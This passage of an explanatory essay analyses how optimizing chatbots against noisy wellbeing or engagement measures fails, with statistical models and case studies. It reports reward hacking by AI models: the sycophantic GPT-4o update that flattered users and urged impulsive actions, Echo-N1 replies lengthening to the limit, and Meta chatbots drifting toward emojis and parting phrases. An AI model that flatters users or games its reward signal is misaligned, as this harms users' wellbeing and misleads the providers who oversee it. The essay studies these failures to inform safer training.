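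| Drafts (n) | KL divergence (nats) | Expected score | Expected wellbeing | Wellbeing if the measure were perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

The score always rises by twice the real gain in wellbeing, but wellbeing never stops rising. The last column shows that the noise reduces the real gain by less than the inflated score might suggest. The provider gets 71 percent (the square root of the reliability) of the gain a perfect measure would deliver, and best-of-100 with this measure does as well as best-of-16 with a perfect one.

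The real part of a rise also has a ceiling. Aouad and colleagues prove that if the true value of replies is normal with standard deviation σ, a KL divergence of K nats can raise its average by at most σ√(2K). For best-of-1,000 the ceiling is 3.44, so at least 1.14 points of the 4.58 in the table must be error. They also found that their reward models' behaviour was much like choosing among independent normal draws using noisy comparisons. This gives the simple model some support, but only for the gap between a reward model's prediction and M.

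Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, tested a similar formula on a different kind of selection. They had language models rewrite their own instructions, chose the rewrite that scored best on a set of questions, and compared its lead over the average candidate on those questions with its lead on held-out questions. When they used 16 questions to choose, the lead on held-out questions was between 1 and 51 percent of the lead on the original questions. The formula predicted this fraction with an average error of 0.064, but overestimated it where the true effects had heavy tails.

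The formula implies that the winner should beat the average candidate, but the average candidate may be worse than what the provider already has. In the paper's experiments, only 4 to 39 percent of rewrites after the first improved on the instruction they would replace. Suppose a change to a chatbot lowers wellbeing by one point, and the test of it has a normal error with a standard deviation of one point. The test will show a gain about one time in six. When it does, the error averages 1.53 points, so the provider sees an average gain of about half a point from a change that lowers wellbeing by a full point. A provider that tests many such changes, each on a fresh group of users, and adopts those that show a gain could report repeated improvements while wellbeing declines. To avoid this bias in its reports, it would have to compare the first and latest versions on people whose answers weren't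 used to choose between versions.

### Errors with heavier tails

When errors are normally distributed, large ones are extremely rare, so a very high score is far more likely to come from a good reply with a moderate error than from an ordinary reply with a huge one. When errors are heavy-tailed, a very high score usually comes from one enormous error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) defines heavy-tailed errors as those whose chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x.

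Suppose that half of all replies help the user (G = 1) and half don't (G = 0). The error in the score could follow any of three distributions, each with a variance of 1, so that the reliability is 0.2 in every case. The first is normal. The second is the Laplace distribution, whose density falls by a constant factor with each step away from zero. The third is a heavy-tailed Student's t distribution with density proportional to 1/(1 + x²)². A helpful reply with score s has an error of s − 1, and an unhelpful one has an error of s, so the odds that the reply helps are the density at s − 1 divided by the density at s. These odds are e^(s − 1/2) for normal errors, a constant 4.1 for Laplace errors once s is above 1, and ((1 + s²)/(1 + (s − 1)²))² for the heavy-tailed errors.

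| Score | Replies that help: normal error | Laplace error | Heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 80% | 86% |
| 5 | 99% | 80% | 70% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 80% | 60% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 80% | 55% |

At a score of 2, the heavy-tailed measure looks the best of the three. Its share of helpful replies peaks at 87 percent near a score of 1.6, then falls toward 50 percent, the share expected from replies chosen at random. High scores are also easy to find, since about one draft in 430 scores above 5 and one in 4,000 above 10. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Whether or Where?* that this pattern holds generally when the true value has an upper limit and the error is independent of it. The true value of the highest-scoring reply climbs toward that limit under normal errors, levels off under Laplace errors, and returns to the average under heavy-tailed errors.

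El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, named the two worse outcomes. They look at the correlation between M and G among only the highest-scoring options. Goodhart's law is weak if this correlation falls to about zero, so that selecting harder is useless, and strong if it turns negative, so that selecting harder does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, added a benign case and based the definitions on what happens to average wellbeing as the score threshold rises:

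- **Benign:** the correlation among top scorers goes to zero, but wellbeing still goes to its maximum.
- **Weak:** wellbeing stays below some level short of its maximum.
- **Strong:** wellbeing goes to its minimum.

In the example, normally distributed errors are benign and Laplace errors are weak under both papers' definitions. The heavy-tailed errors are strong by the 2024 definition, because among the top-scoring replies, a higher score means a less helpful reply. They are weak by the 2025 definition, because wellbeing falls back only to its average. This matters to a provider because errors that are strong by the 2024 definition can still leave users no worse off than with the base model.

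El-Mhamdi and Hoang also give a rule of thumb for how selective one can safely be when the errors follow a power law, a common kind of heavy tail. With a correlation of 0.9 between measure and goal, which is very high for a psychological measure, selecting more narrowly than the top 49 percent may be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1 percent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. They derive the rule for small errors, so it is more useful as a warning than as a precise cutoff. In the example above, the correlation is only 0.45, yet selection still helps up to a score of about 1.6.

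Heavy tails also undermine the idea of training only a little. Kwa and colleagues prove that when a reward is heavy-tailed, a model can reach an arbitrarily high average reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence, with no gain in true value. With the heavy-tailed error above, about one reply in five million has an error over 100, and these errors average 150. If training makes such replies 1 percent of the total, the average score rises by about 1.5, but the KL divergence is only 0.1 nats. Shifting a normal error with the same variance by 1.5 would take 1.1 nats. A provider monitoring only the divergence would conclude that the model had hardly changed.

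Best-of-n is less exposed to this problem because it can make any reply at most n times as likely. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves a limit of this kind for a broad class of heavy tails that excludes power laws. The provider can also cap the reward. A mood rating on a 0 to 100 scale is already capped, but a reward model trained to predict it may output any number unless the developer limits its output.

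### Errors that depend on wellbeing

So far the errors have been independent of wellbeing, which is unlikely for a chatbot. People in distress may rate their mood more erratically, for example, or thank a chatbot out of politeness. Majka and El-Mhamdi drop the assumption. If G and E are jointly normal with covariance c, expected wellbeing at a high score is approximately

M × (Var(G) + c) / (Var(G) + Var(E) + 2c)

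If wellbeing varies more than the error does, wellbeing still rises on average with the score, whatever the covariance c between wellbeing and error. Otherwise, wellbeing can fall as the score rises. For example, if Var(G) = 1, Var(E) = 4 and c = −1.5, wellbeing falls on average by a quarter of a point for each point the score rises. But this measure would correlate negatively with wellbeing even before training, and a provider that checked it against an old log of conversations would notice.

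A more insidious problem is error whose spread, rather than its average, depends on wellbeing. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) treats good and bad replies as two groups with normally distributed scores. If good replies score higher on average but bad replies' scores are more spread out, best-of-n helps at first and then does harm. The best bad draft catches up with the best good one at roughly

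n* = exp( (difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) )

Suppose good replies score one point higher on average than bad ones, with a standard deviation of 1. Then n* is about 3,000 if the standard deviation for bad replies is 1.25, but about 7 if it is 1.5. A provider could easily overlook that difference in spread, and couldn't detect it from the averages alone.

Dependence between the error and wellbeing does more harm when the error is heavy-tailed. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which large errors occur mainly when wellbeing is low, so maximizing the score drives wellbeing to its minimum. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that this can happen even if the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of wellbeing.

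They also simulate a recommendation algorithm whose users' tastes drift toward whatever they have already consumed. The measure of satisfaction understates this drift. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, measured and real satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8. But the version with the highest measured satisfaction, 61,099, had a real satisfaction of only 986, while the best available version had 56,539. The simulation is deliberately simple, but a provider could make the same mistake by scoring a chatbot on how satisfied users would be if its replies left their habits unchanged.

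### Random error and error attached to a kind of reply

Errors also differ in whether more data removes them. If a user taps the wrong number or has just had a bad phone call, the resulting error in the rating is unrelated to the reply. Such errors cancel out over many users. If one rating has a reliability of 0.5, the average of four independent ratings of the same reply has a reliability of 0.8, and the average of 16 has a reliability of 0.94.

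An error attached to a kind of reply doesn't cancel out. If flattery adds five points to a mood rating without making anyone's life better, a million ratings will establish those five points very precisely. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible replies. Here they could be useful advice, a bland answer and flattery:

| Reply | How often the base model writes it | True value | Reward |
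|---|---|---|---|
| Useful advice | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Bland answer | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Flattery | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Reward and true value are correlated in the base model's replies, because flattery is too rare to weaken the correlation much. A random reply has an average true value of 0.74. Best-of-4 raises this to 0.84, mostly by replacing bland answers with useful advice. Although no user made a random mistake, the average falls to 0.76 with best-of-16 and to 0.54 with best-of-64, because by then nearly three quarters of the winners are flattery.

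Careful data collection doesn't necessarily prevent this. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which the data come from random assignment and the researcher tests the model on separate data. The fitted model is a straight line but the true relationship isn't, so the option that looks best is worth nothing. A chatbot provider can remove some errors by randomly assigning replies to users, but not those that arise because the reward model assumes the wrong shape for the relationship.

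Reward models can also turn random error into systematic error. Almost no two users receive the same reply, so the reward model can't rely on an average of many ratings for each reply and instead learns from features that many replies share. For example, 1,000 stock phrases might have no effect on mood and each appear in 30 rated chats, with a random error of 8 points per rating. The average rating for a phrase will typically be off by about 1.5 points, and the phrase with the largest positive error will appear to raise mood by almost 5. A reward model that learns this error will add the false bonus every time the phrase appears, so training will favor the phrase. With 3,000 ratings per phrase, the largest false bonus shrinks to about half a point.

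Hu and Tang found a similar effect of sample size in their pre-registered experiments, which reused the same questions in every round. The final score exceeded real accuracy by 13 to 20 percentage points with 16 questions and by 1 to 5 points with 256. More data therefore reduces false bonuses that arise by chance, but it does not reduce the five points from flattery.

### Reliability of wellbeing scales

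The reliability of a mood rating is hard to measure because someone who answers differently an hour later may really feel different. In *Assessing the reliability of single-item momentary affective measurements in experience sampling*, Dejonckheere, Demeyer and colleagues address this by repeating a randomly chosen question within the same short survey and treating any difference between the two answers as error. According to *How do you assess the reliability of single-item ratings in ESM / EMA?*, a blog post from the survey software maker m-Path, about 27 percent of the variance in a person's ratings over time is noise, or roughly 8 points on a scale from 0 to 100, which implies a reliability of about 0.73.

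Longer questionnaires are more reliable. The Satisfaction with Life Scale, which Ed Diener and colleagues introduced in 1985, has five statements and a score from 5 to 35. They reported an internal consistency of 0.87 and a correlation of 0.82 between answers two months apart. The PERMA-Profiler, which Julie Butler and Margaret Kern published in 2016, covers positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. Its internal consistency is about 0.94 overall, but only about 0.72 for engagement.

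These figures are respectable, but they measure how well a scale distinguishes one person from another, or one moment in a person's day from another. For training, the r in the formula above has to measure how well the scale distinguishes one reply from another, and replies account for very little of the variation in people's answers. If the choice of reply typically changes a user's mood at the end of a chat by 2 points, and the rating has a random error of 8 points, the reliability is 4/(4 + 64), or about 0.06, even if nothing else in the user's day affects the rating.

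The figure is far lower for a survey some weeks later. Given Luettgau and colleagues' null result, a single chat probably has a tiny effect on life satisfaction. Suppose, generously, that chats differ in their effects by 0.2 points on the 5 to 35 scale. People's scores have a standard deviation of about 6.4 points, so one survey answer has a reliability of about 0.001 as evidence about one chat. A provider would have to average about 1,000 answers for each kind of reply to reach a reliability of 0.5. If it had also surveyed the same people beforehand, and the correlation of 0.82 held, about 340 answers would be enough.

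Individual survey answers are too noisy to train on, but this objection is weaker for a provider with a few million users, if enough of them opt in, because this kind of noise averages out. Even reliable ratings can be biased, though. A person who always rates flattering chats too highly will do so both times when a survey repeats the question, and the researchers will count the matching answers as evidence of reliability. Similarly, a model judge could give the same reply the same grade every time and be consistently wrong about what helps people.

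### What a provider would have to measure

To find out whether its reward model is in the benign, weak or strong case, a provider needs to know how people fare after the replies that the reward model ranks highest. Gui and colleagues show why the top ranks matter so much. With u again standing for a reply's position in the ranking, let Q(u) be the average true value of replies at that position. The expected value of the winner in best-of-n is

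V(n) = average of Q(u), weighted by n·uⁿ⁻¹

With n = 64, nearly half the weight falls on the top 1 percent of replies. V can fall only if Q falls somewhere, and Q can fall within that top 1 percent even when the reward model is accurate on the other 99 percent.

Reward scores alone aren't enough to determine how much of a rise is error. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of two open reward models were mostly consistent with light tails, but they point out that errors in practice are probably not independent of true value. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) estimates the shape of the score distribution separately for each prompt. This is easy to do because it requires no information about outcomes, but for the same reason it can't distinguish a high score due to a very good reply from one due to a large error. Gui and colleagues found that in six of 65 combinations of task and reward model, the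 top-scoring eighth of replies was worse than average. All six were in programming, where they could detect the problem because a computer can check whether a program works.

A provider has no such check for wellbeing and would need an experiment. It could randomly assign users to receive replies from the middle of the ranking, the top 1 percent or the top 0.1 percent, and survey them some weeks later. If a single chat shifts life satisfaction by 0.2 points, detecting that with the usual 80 percent power requires about 16,000 users in each group. If a month of such replies shifts it by a full point, about 660 are enough. The follow-up survey also has to use a different measure from the one the reward model predicts. Otherwise flattery could inflate both, and the experiment would show wellbeing rising when it wasn't.

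Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that the strong case is the plausible default, since the more favorable results depend on narrow conditions that real errors are unlikely to meet, and that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. They are right that a good result in the top 1 percent doesn't guarantee one in the top 0.01 percent. But their conclusion concerns strong optimization, and Gui and colleagues prove a bound that is useful when optimization is mild. If the reward model goes wrong only in the top fraction δ of replies, the average outcome of best-of-n changes by at most n·δ times the full range of outcomes. A flaw confined to the top one in 10,000 replies can therefore shift the average outcome of best-of-16 by at most 0.16 percent of that range. Reinforcement learning has no such bound, because it can make a one-in-10,000 reply the chatbot's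 usual one.

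## Extremal failure: when a measure leaves the range where it was tested

Reinforcement learning can make a chatbot's replies very different from the data on which the provider tested its measure. If the measure stops tracking wellbeing once replies differ too much from that data, optimization is safe only up to that point, and the provider needs a way to tell when it has passed it.

### A narrow range or a change of regime

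Suppose a provider is studying validating remarks, such as "anyone would feel that way". Let v be the average number of them a user gets per chat, and suppose the wellbeing that results is

G = 2v − 0.5v²

The first remarks comfort people, but later ones crowd out anything the user might need to hear. The provider's log only covers values of v from 0 to 1. The true slope falls from 2 to 1 over that range, so a straight line fitted there has a slope of 1.5.

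| Validating remarks per chat | Gain the line predicts | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 0 |
| 5 | 7.5 | −2.5 |

Training on the line's predictions pushes v up without limit, though users are best off with two remarks and no better off with four than with none. The line would still pass any test on held-out chats from the same log, because it accounts for 99 percent of the variation in G when v is between 0 and 1.

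The bend can in principle be detected from data inside the tested range, but this takes many more answers than detecting the slope. If each survey answer has a random error of one point, detecting the slope with 80 percent power takes about 40 answers, and detecting the bend takes about 5,600. A handful of answers from users who get three remarks per chat would also reveal the bend, because the line is off by three points there. Noisier surveys raise all these numbers by the same factor, so a small trial outside the range is still more informative about the bend than a very large log from inside it.

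In this example the relationship is one smooth curve, and the mistake is to fit a line to a short piece of it. Extremal failure can also come from a change of regime. Suppose wellbeing really does rise by 1.5 per remark up to v = 2.5, but beyond that users start bringing the chatbot every small decision for approval and stop asking their friends. The line is then exactly right for everyone in the log, and no amount of data from below 2.5 would reveal the change. Demski and Garrabrant relate extremal failure to the difference between interpolating and extrapolating. They find this kind of failure especially worrying because behavior can change sharply with little or no warning.

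Either mechanism can make the reward model mispredict the measure, or make the measure stop tracking wellbeing, as when users sincerely give high ratings to a chatbot that is isolating them. Collecting new ratings reveals the first problem but not the second.

### The peak in Gao and colleagues' experiments

The classic measurements, by Gao and colleagues, concern the first link. Their gold reward model had 6 billion parameters, and they trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of its comparisons. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gold score R:

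best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α determines the early gains and β determines how fast they erode. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, then checked it against a run with n up to 60,000.

Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = α/2β for best-of-n and d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. The whole gain is gone at twice the peak distance for best-of-n, which is four times the KL divergence at the peak, and at 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak for reinforcement learning. Both curves are flat near the top. A developer that overshoots the best-of-n peak by 44 percent in KL divergence loses only 4 percent of the gain. If wellbeing measures failed this gradually, a provider wouldn't need to know the limit very precisely, but the same overshoot would lose more of the gain if it caused a change of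 regime.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of β to extremal failure. In their example, longer answers are always better in the training data, so the reward model learns to favor length, and optimization then lengthens answers past the point where this improves them. El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved that heavy-tailed error can also make harder selection counterproductive, so a fall in the gold score doesn't by itself prove extremal failure.

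Larger reward models had a smaller β. Training them on more comparisons also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 they did little better than chance. The size of the model being optimized against them hardly mattered, since models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence.

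None of this gives a provider a specific number of nats to use for wellbeing. OpenAI's figure for tasks such as summarization was about 10 nats. In the validation example, suppose the base model makes an average of half a validating remark per chat, scattered at random (a Poisson distribution). Training that raises the average to v and changes nothing else has a KL divergence of v·log(v/0.5) − v + 0.5. Wellbeing then peaks at 1.3 nats and falls back to its starting level at 3.8 nats. A limit of 10 nats would allow about six remarks per chat.

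### Newer searches for a safe limit

The largest recent follow-up, by Aouad and colleagues, ties the budget to the logarithm of the number of comparisons. They trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and by their formula that 500-fold increase adds only 6.2 nats to the budget. The pattern held even when noise had flipped a third of the labels. But they optimized only by best-of-n with up to 8,192 drafts and by giving more weight to high-scoring replies in a fixed pool. Both methods can only choose among replies the base model wrote, so the results are weak evidence about replies it would hardly ever write. They list policy training and human preferences among the things still to test.

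Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, did train the policies (the models that write the replies). They used creative writing, where no program can check the answer. Their gold standard was a large language-model judge trained on Reddit votes. Smaller judges compared pairs of stories that the policy generated during training, and the policy learned to favor the winners. Some judges reasoned before giving a verdict, and others gave only the verdict.

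On a fixed set of human-written stories, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often than the verdict-only judges did at every size, but the verdict-only judges trained the better writer in seven of eight matched comparisons. With one reasoning judge, the writer's gold rating rose to 803 and then fell to 501. At the same stage, a writer trained with that judge before it had any training as a judge was rated 542. An intermediate version of this judge, with 79.2 percent accuracy, also trained a better writer than a later version with 82.3 percent. The researchers trained the two kinds of judge differently, so reasoning may not be the cause of the difference between the writers.

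The writing model's size mattered here, unlike in the 2022 experiments. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the largest writing model peaked at around step 130 and the next largest at around step 320, while the two smallest were still near their best when the run ended at around step 460. Raychev and colleagues suggest that larger models may find a judge's weaknesses sooner, but they haven't established the mechanism. If they are right, a limit that a provider measures on its current model could be too high for a larger successor.

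Too much caution also limits improvement. In a separate test with a verdict-only judge, the weakest KL penalty, which discourages moving away from the starting model, gave the highest peak gold rating, 1,122, compared with 357 for the strongest. Raychev and colleagues say their data don't establish a safe KL threshold. Developers can limit optimization with KL penalties, early stopping or ensembles of reward models, but they still have to decide how strict the limit should be.

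The gold judge may also have been used outside the range where it was tested. It agreed with 79 percent of the Reddit votes on human-written stories, but that doesn't guarantee it can rate stories from a heavily trained model. In one run, 94 percent of the stories from the best-rated version began with the same line. When the researchers used a different judge to compare writers trained by the two methods, the verdict-only writers won 42 of 80 comparisons, which is inconclusive. A provider that checks its chatbot with a large model judge has the same problem, because it will have validated that judge on ordinary conversations. A judge that sees one chat at a time also can't detect that every chat opens with the same consoling sentence.

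The rise and fall isn't universal. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) summarizes work by Khalaf and colleagues that finds four possible shapes, depending on conditions: steady improvement, a rise and fall, an immediate decline, and a decline followed by improvement. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* calls the rise and fall inevitable, but only for a broad class of methods that select among finished replies. If the decline is immediate, even mild optimization does harm. If improvement follows the decline, a provider that stops at the first bad result misses the later gain. The shape depends on how the measure's errors relate to the replies that optimization favors, so a provider can't assume mild optimization is safe just because it was safe with other measures.

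### Training for warmth and empathy

Some experiments come closer to what a wellbeing objective would reward. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote the chatbot's side of 1,617 real conversations to be warmer while keeping the content, then trained five models to imitate the rewritten replies. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.2 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average rise was 7.4 points, below the 10 to 30 points given in the paper's abstract.

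The gap between the warm and original models widened to 11.9 points when the user mentioned being sad, and to 12.1 when the user expressed an emotion along with a false belief. Two models trained on cold rewrites of the same conversations did about as well as the originals or better, so the extra training alone doesn't explain the errors. The warm models mostly scored as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a provider relying on those tests would have missed the problem.

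The experiment is good evidence that training for warmth can make a model less accurate even when the training examples are no less accurate. It doesn't demonstrate over-optimization, because it used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates fixed examples rather than searching for whatever scores highest. A provider whose rubric rewards warmth should still expect some risk of the same side effect.

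It is harder to say whether the side effect is an extremal failure, because Ibrahim and colleagues measured errors at only two points, before training and after two passes through the data. The failure is extremal if errors jump once warmth passes some level, but not if they rise steadily from the first step, since warmth and accuracy would then conflict even in the range a provider would have tested. Two measurements can't distinguish these cases. Factual errors are also only one way a warm chatbot could fail its users.

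The company NatureSelect used reinforcement learning to train a companion chatbot on empathy. *Echo-N1* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared two reward models for this training. One was a scalar model, which outputs a single number, and the other was a generative model, which reasons in text about what the user needs and then decides whether a reply beats a reference answer. The scalar model was more accurate on held-out preferences (98 percent against 93 percent) and on replies from an unfamiliar model (78 percent against 69 percent), though the generative model faced a stricter test because it had to be right with the two replies in either order.

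The scalar model failed almost as soon as training began. Within a few steps, the chatbot's replies grew longer until they hit the maximum length, while the reward kept rising. Zhang and colleagues trace this to the preference data, in which the preferred replies were usually longer. They checked by hand and found that the longer replies often were better. Length was a sound guide to quality within the range of that data, but training pushed replies far outside it, much as in the example Gao and colleagues had given three years earlier.

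The generative model's reward rose steadily, with no such collapse. But the generative run also used reference answers, all-or-nothing scores and a second reward model that checked whether replies sounded human. Giving the scalar model reference answers delayed its collapse from about 3,000 training samples to about 4,000, and all-or-nothing scores delayed it too. So part of the generative model's advantage probably came from these additions.

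Zhang and colleagues found a similar reversal with the reward model for human-sounding replies. One version was given only the reply, and the other was also given the conversation. On a test set of odd replies that had fooled earlier judges, the reply-only version was right 91 percent of the time and the other only 31 percent. But in training, the reply-only version led the chatbot to write natural-sounding replies that made little sense in context, so the researchers had to use the version that included the conversation.

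### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case in a deployed product is an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model, which the company finished releasing on April 25, 2025 and began withdrawing on April 28 because it was too agreeable. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update flattered people and also validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

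The update combined several changes, including new ways of using memory, fresher data, and an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, explained more simply that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

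Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the validation example shows how such changes can do harm together. Suppose users get one validating remark per chat, and each of three changes adds one more. Any single change raises wellbeing from 1.5 to 2, so three separate tests all come out well. Together the changes bring the total to four remarks, where the gain is zero. OpenAI hasn't published numbers that would show whether its changes combined this way, but its account is consistent with it.

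OpenAI's checks before release didn't catch the problem. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process and launched the model because of the user data.

The test users did like the new version, so the reward model's predictions of their approval may have been quite accurate, unlike those of the scalar model in *Echo-N1*, which failed outside its range. The failure was in the link between approval and what was good for users. It was causal if agreeable replies had never helped anyone, and extremal if they helped at the earlier level of agreeableness but not at the new one. Extremal failure is somewhat more likely, because OpenAI said the rating signal is often useful and the changes looked harmless separately.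 Telling the two apart would require data on how users fared at several levels of agreeableness, which OpenAI has not published. Nothing in its account suggests that the model was influencing how people rated it, so there is no sign of adversarial failure.

### Many mild rounds

A provider could change its model in small steps and collect new ratings after each one. Meta did this with the chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions. For each, the team collected recent conversations, asked annotators which replies were more engaging, and trained new reward models, then a new chat model. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement in randomized seven-day tests. The largest gains were 8.8 percent in how regularly people used the chatbots and 19.4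 percent in how much they used them.

The exception was version 12. A reward model trained on user conversations scored it above its predecessor 70.7 percent of the time, compared with the usual 50 to 65 percent. A second reward model, trained on internal test conversations, scored it higher only 43.7 percent of the time. Among people who used the chatbots at all, usage fell by 2.9 percent. Emoji use also rose sharply. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the model into a region where the reward model was unreliable. They have since aimed for a win rate of about 60 percent, with 65 percent as the limit, and treated a wide gap between the two reward models as a warning. This is one of the few practical limits reported from a real product, although it rests mainly on one failure.

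The limit applies to each round, but selection accumulates across rounds. Best-of-1.5 would produce a 60 percent win rate, since the winner of best-of-n beats a fresh draw with probability n/(n + 1). Selecting again with the same ranking multiplies the values of n, so fourteen such rounds would amount to 1.5¹⁴, or roughly best-of-290, with a KL divergence of 4.7 nats. At 65 percent per round, the total would be best-of-5,800 and 7.7 nats. Meta's reward models changed from round to round, so the real pressure in any one direction was probably lower. But selection for a trait that annotators in every round find engaging would be close to the full amount.

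Chatbots can also pick up habits from the conversations used to train them. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the reward model's input, so using them could not raise the chatbot's reward. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the chatbot imitated earlier turns in the conversations it was continuing. When each round of training uses conversations with the previous version, a habit can grow without being rewarded.

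Small steps are meant to let the reward model keep up, and Meta's data show how quickly one can become outdated. A reward model trained on data up to September 2024 picked the preferred reply 61 percent of the time in live test chats from its own period, but only 50 to 51 percent in batches from the next three months, no better than chance. Accuracy recovered in later reward models trained on the new batches.

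Gao and colleagues worked out what such renewal should be worth. If a developer covers a distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, their formula becomes

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The peak then moves out to k times the original distance. This result depends on α and β staying the same in every round and on distances adding, and it is expected to fail once rounds become very short. Within those limits, many small steps with fresh ratings are much safer than one long step.

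That protection covers only the link between the reward model and the measure. In the validation example, the provider could refit its line after every step. If it surveys wellbeing, the slope falls from 1.5 to 0.5 when v is between 1 and 2, and to −0.5 between 2 and 3, so the provider knows to stop. If it instead asks how much people enjoyed the chat, and enjoyment keeps rising with every remark, each new line slopes upward and the provider continues.

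Meta's annotators judged how engaging replies were, so each round gave the team new data on engagement. The report covers engagement, safety, how well the chatbots kept to their characters and various features of their replies, but not users' wellbeing. The closest measure is the share of replies with positive sentiment, which rose from about 45 to 60 percent, but this describes the tone of the chatbot's replies rather than how users felt. We therefore can't tell from the report whether users were doing better, worse or about the same as engagement rose over fifteen versions.

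A series of short tests would be a poor way to detect this decline, even with a wellbeing survey. If a chatbot drifts over ten steps from two validating remarks per chat to three, wellbeing falls by half a point in total but by only 0.05 points per step on average. With a random error of one point per answer, detecting an average step requires about 6,300 answers in each group. Detecting the whole drift requires only about 63 in each group, but the provider must have kept some users on the old version.

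## Causal failure: raising the measure without raising wellbeing

A wellbeing measure can fail even when every reply stays within the range the provider tested. Suppose users who send cheerful messages tend to be doing well. The correlation may be strong across millions of ordinary chats, but nothing in those chats was selecting for cheerful messages. Once training selects for them, the provider needs to know why cheerfulness and wellbeing went together.

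### Three causal structures

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three places where an intervention can break the link between a measure and a goal.

In a shared cause intervention, training acts on something that affects both the measure and wellbeing. Suppose users who leave a chat with a workable plan rate the chat higher and also fare better afterwards. Let X be the quality of the plan, and write

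M = X + error₁

G = X + error₂

where X and the two errors are independent, average zero and have variance 1. The correlation between M and G is then 0.5. If training sets X to 2 in every chat, ratings and wellbeing both rise by 2 points on average, so the provider has done real good. But the remaining differences between ratings come entirely from error₁, which has nothing to do with wellbeing. Before training, picking the best of 16 chats by rating would have selected for 1.25 points of wellbeing. After training, it selects for none. A provider that evaluated the first round would conclude that training on ratings works, and would have no reason to expect the second round to achieve nothing.

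An intermediary intervention changes something in the causal chain between wellbeing and the measure. Suppose the provider uses software to score users' moods from their messages. People who are doing well write more cheerfully, and the software scores cheerful messages higher. A chatbot that changes the subject whenever someone brings up bad news will receive more cheerful messages and score better without improving the user's situation.

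In metric manipulation, the intervention changes the measure directly. If the provider moves the starting point of its mood slider from 5 to 8, hurried users will leave it there and the average mood rating will rise. When the chatbot itself finds a way to influence the rating or the record, the failure is adversarial.

A correlation of 0.5 in an old log is compatible with any of these structures, and also with the provider's hope that training will raise the measure by improving people's lives. A larger log of the same kind won't settle which is true, because that depends on how training raises the measure.

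### Meta's experiment with hearts

Han and colleagues provide the most detailed public example, from the project that trained Meta's assistant on heart reactions. They wanted a signal that was plentiful, clearly positive or negative, and related to long-term satisfaction. Their evidence for the relation to satisfaction was a positive link between hearts and second-week activity, which held when they controlled for the number of prompts and image requests a user made on the first day. Thumbs-up had a weaker positive link to activity, and thumbs-down had a negative one.

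The link between hearts and later activity could easily come from a shared cause. People who like the assistant from the start may both give hearts and come back, in which case persuading someone to give one more heart wouldn't make them return. The published results of the live test cover hearts but not retention.

The reward model, a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, predicted hearts very well. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, the average score it gave their responses to a fixed set of 10,000 prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests. The researchers hadn't trained any of those versions on hearts, so the correlation was evidence about ordinary differences between models.

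They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model, weighting helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3 in all three and varying only the weight on predicted hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts in the live test | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
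| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

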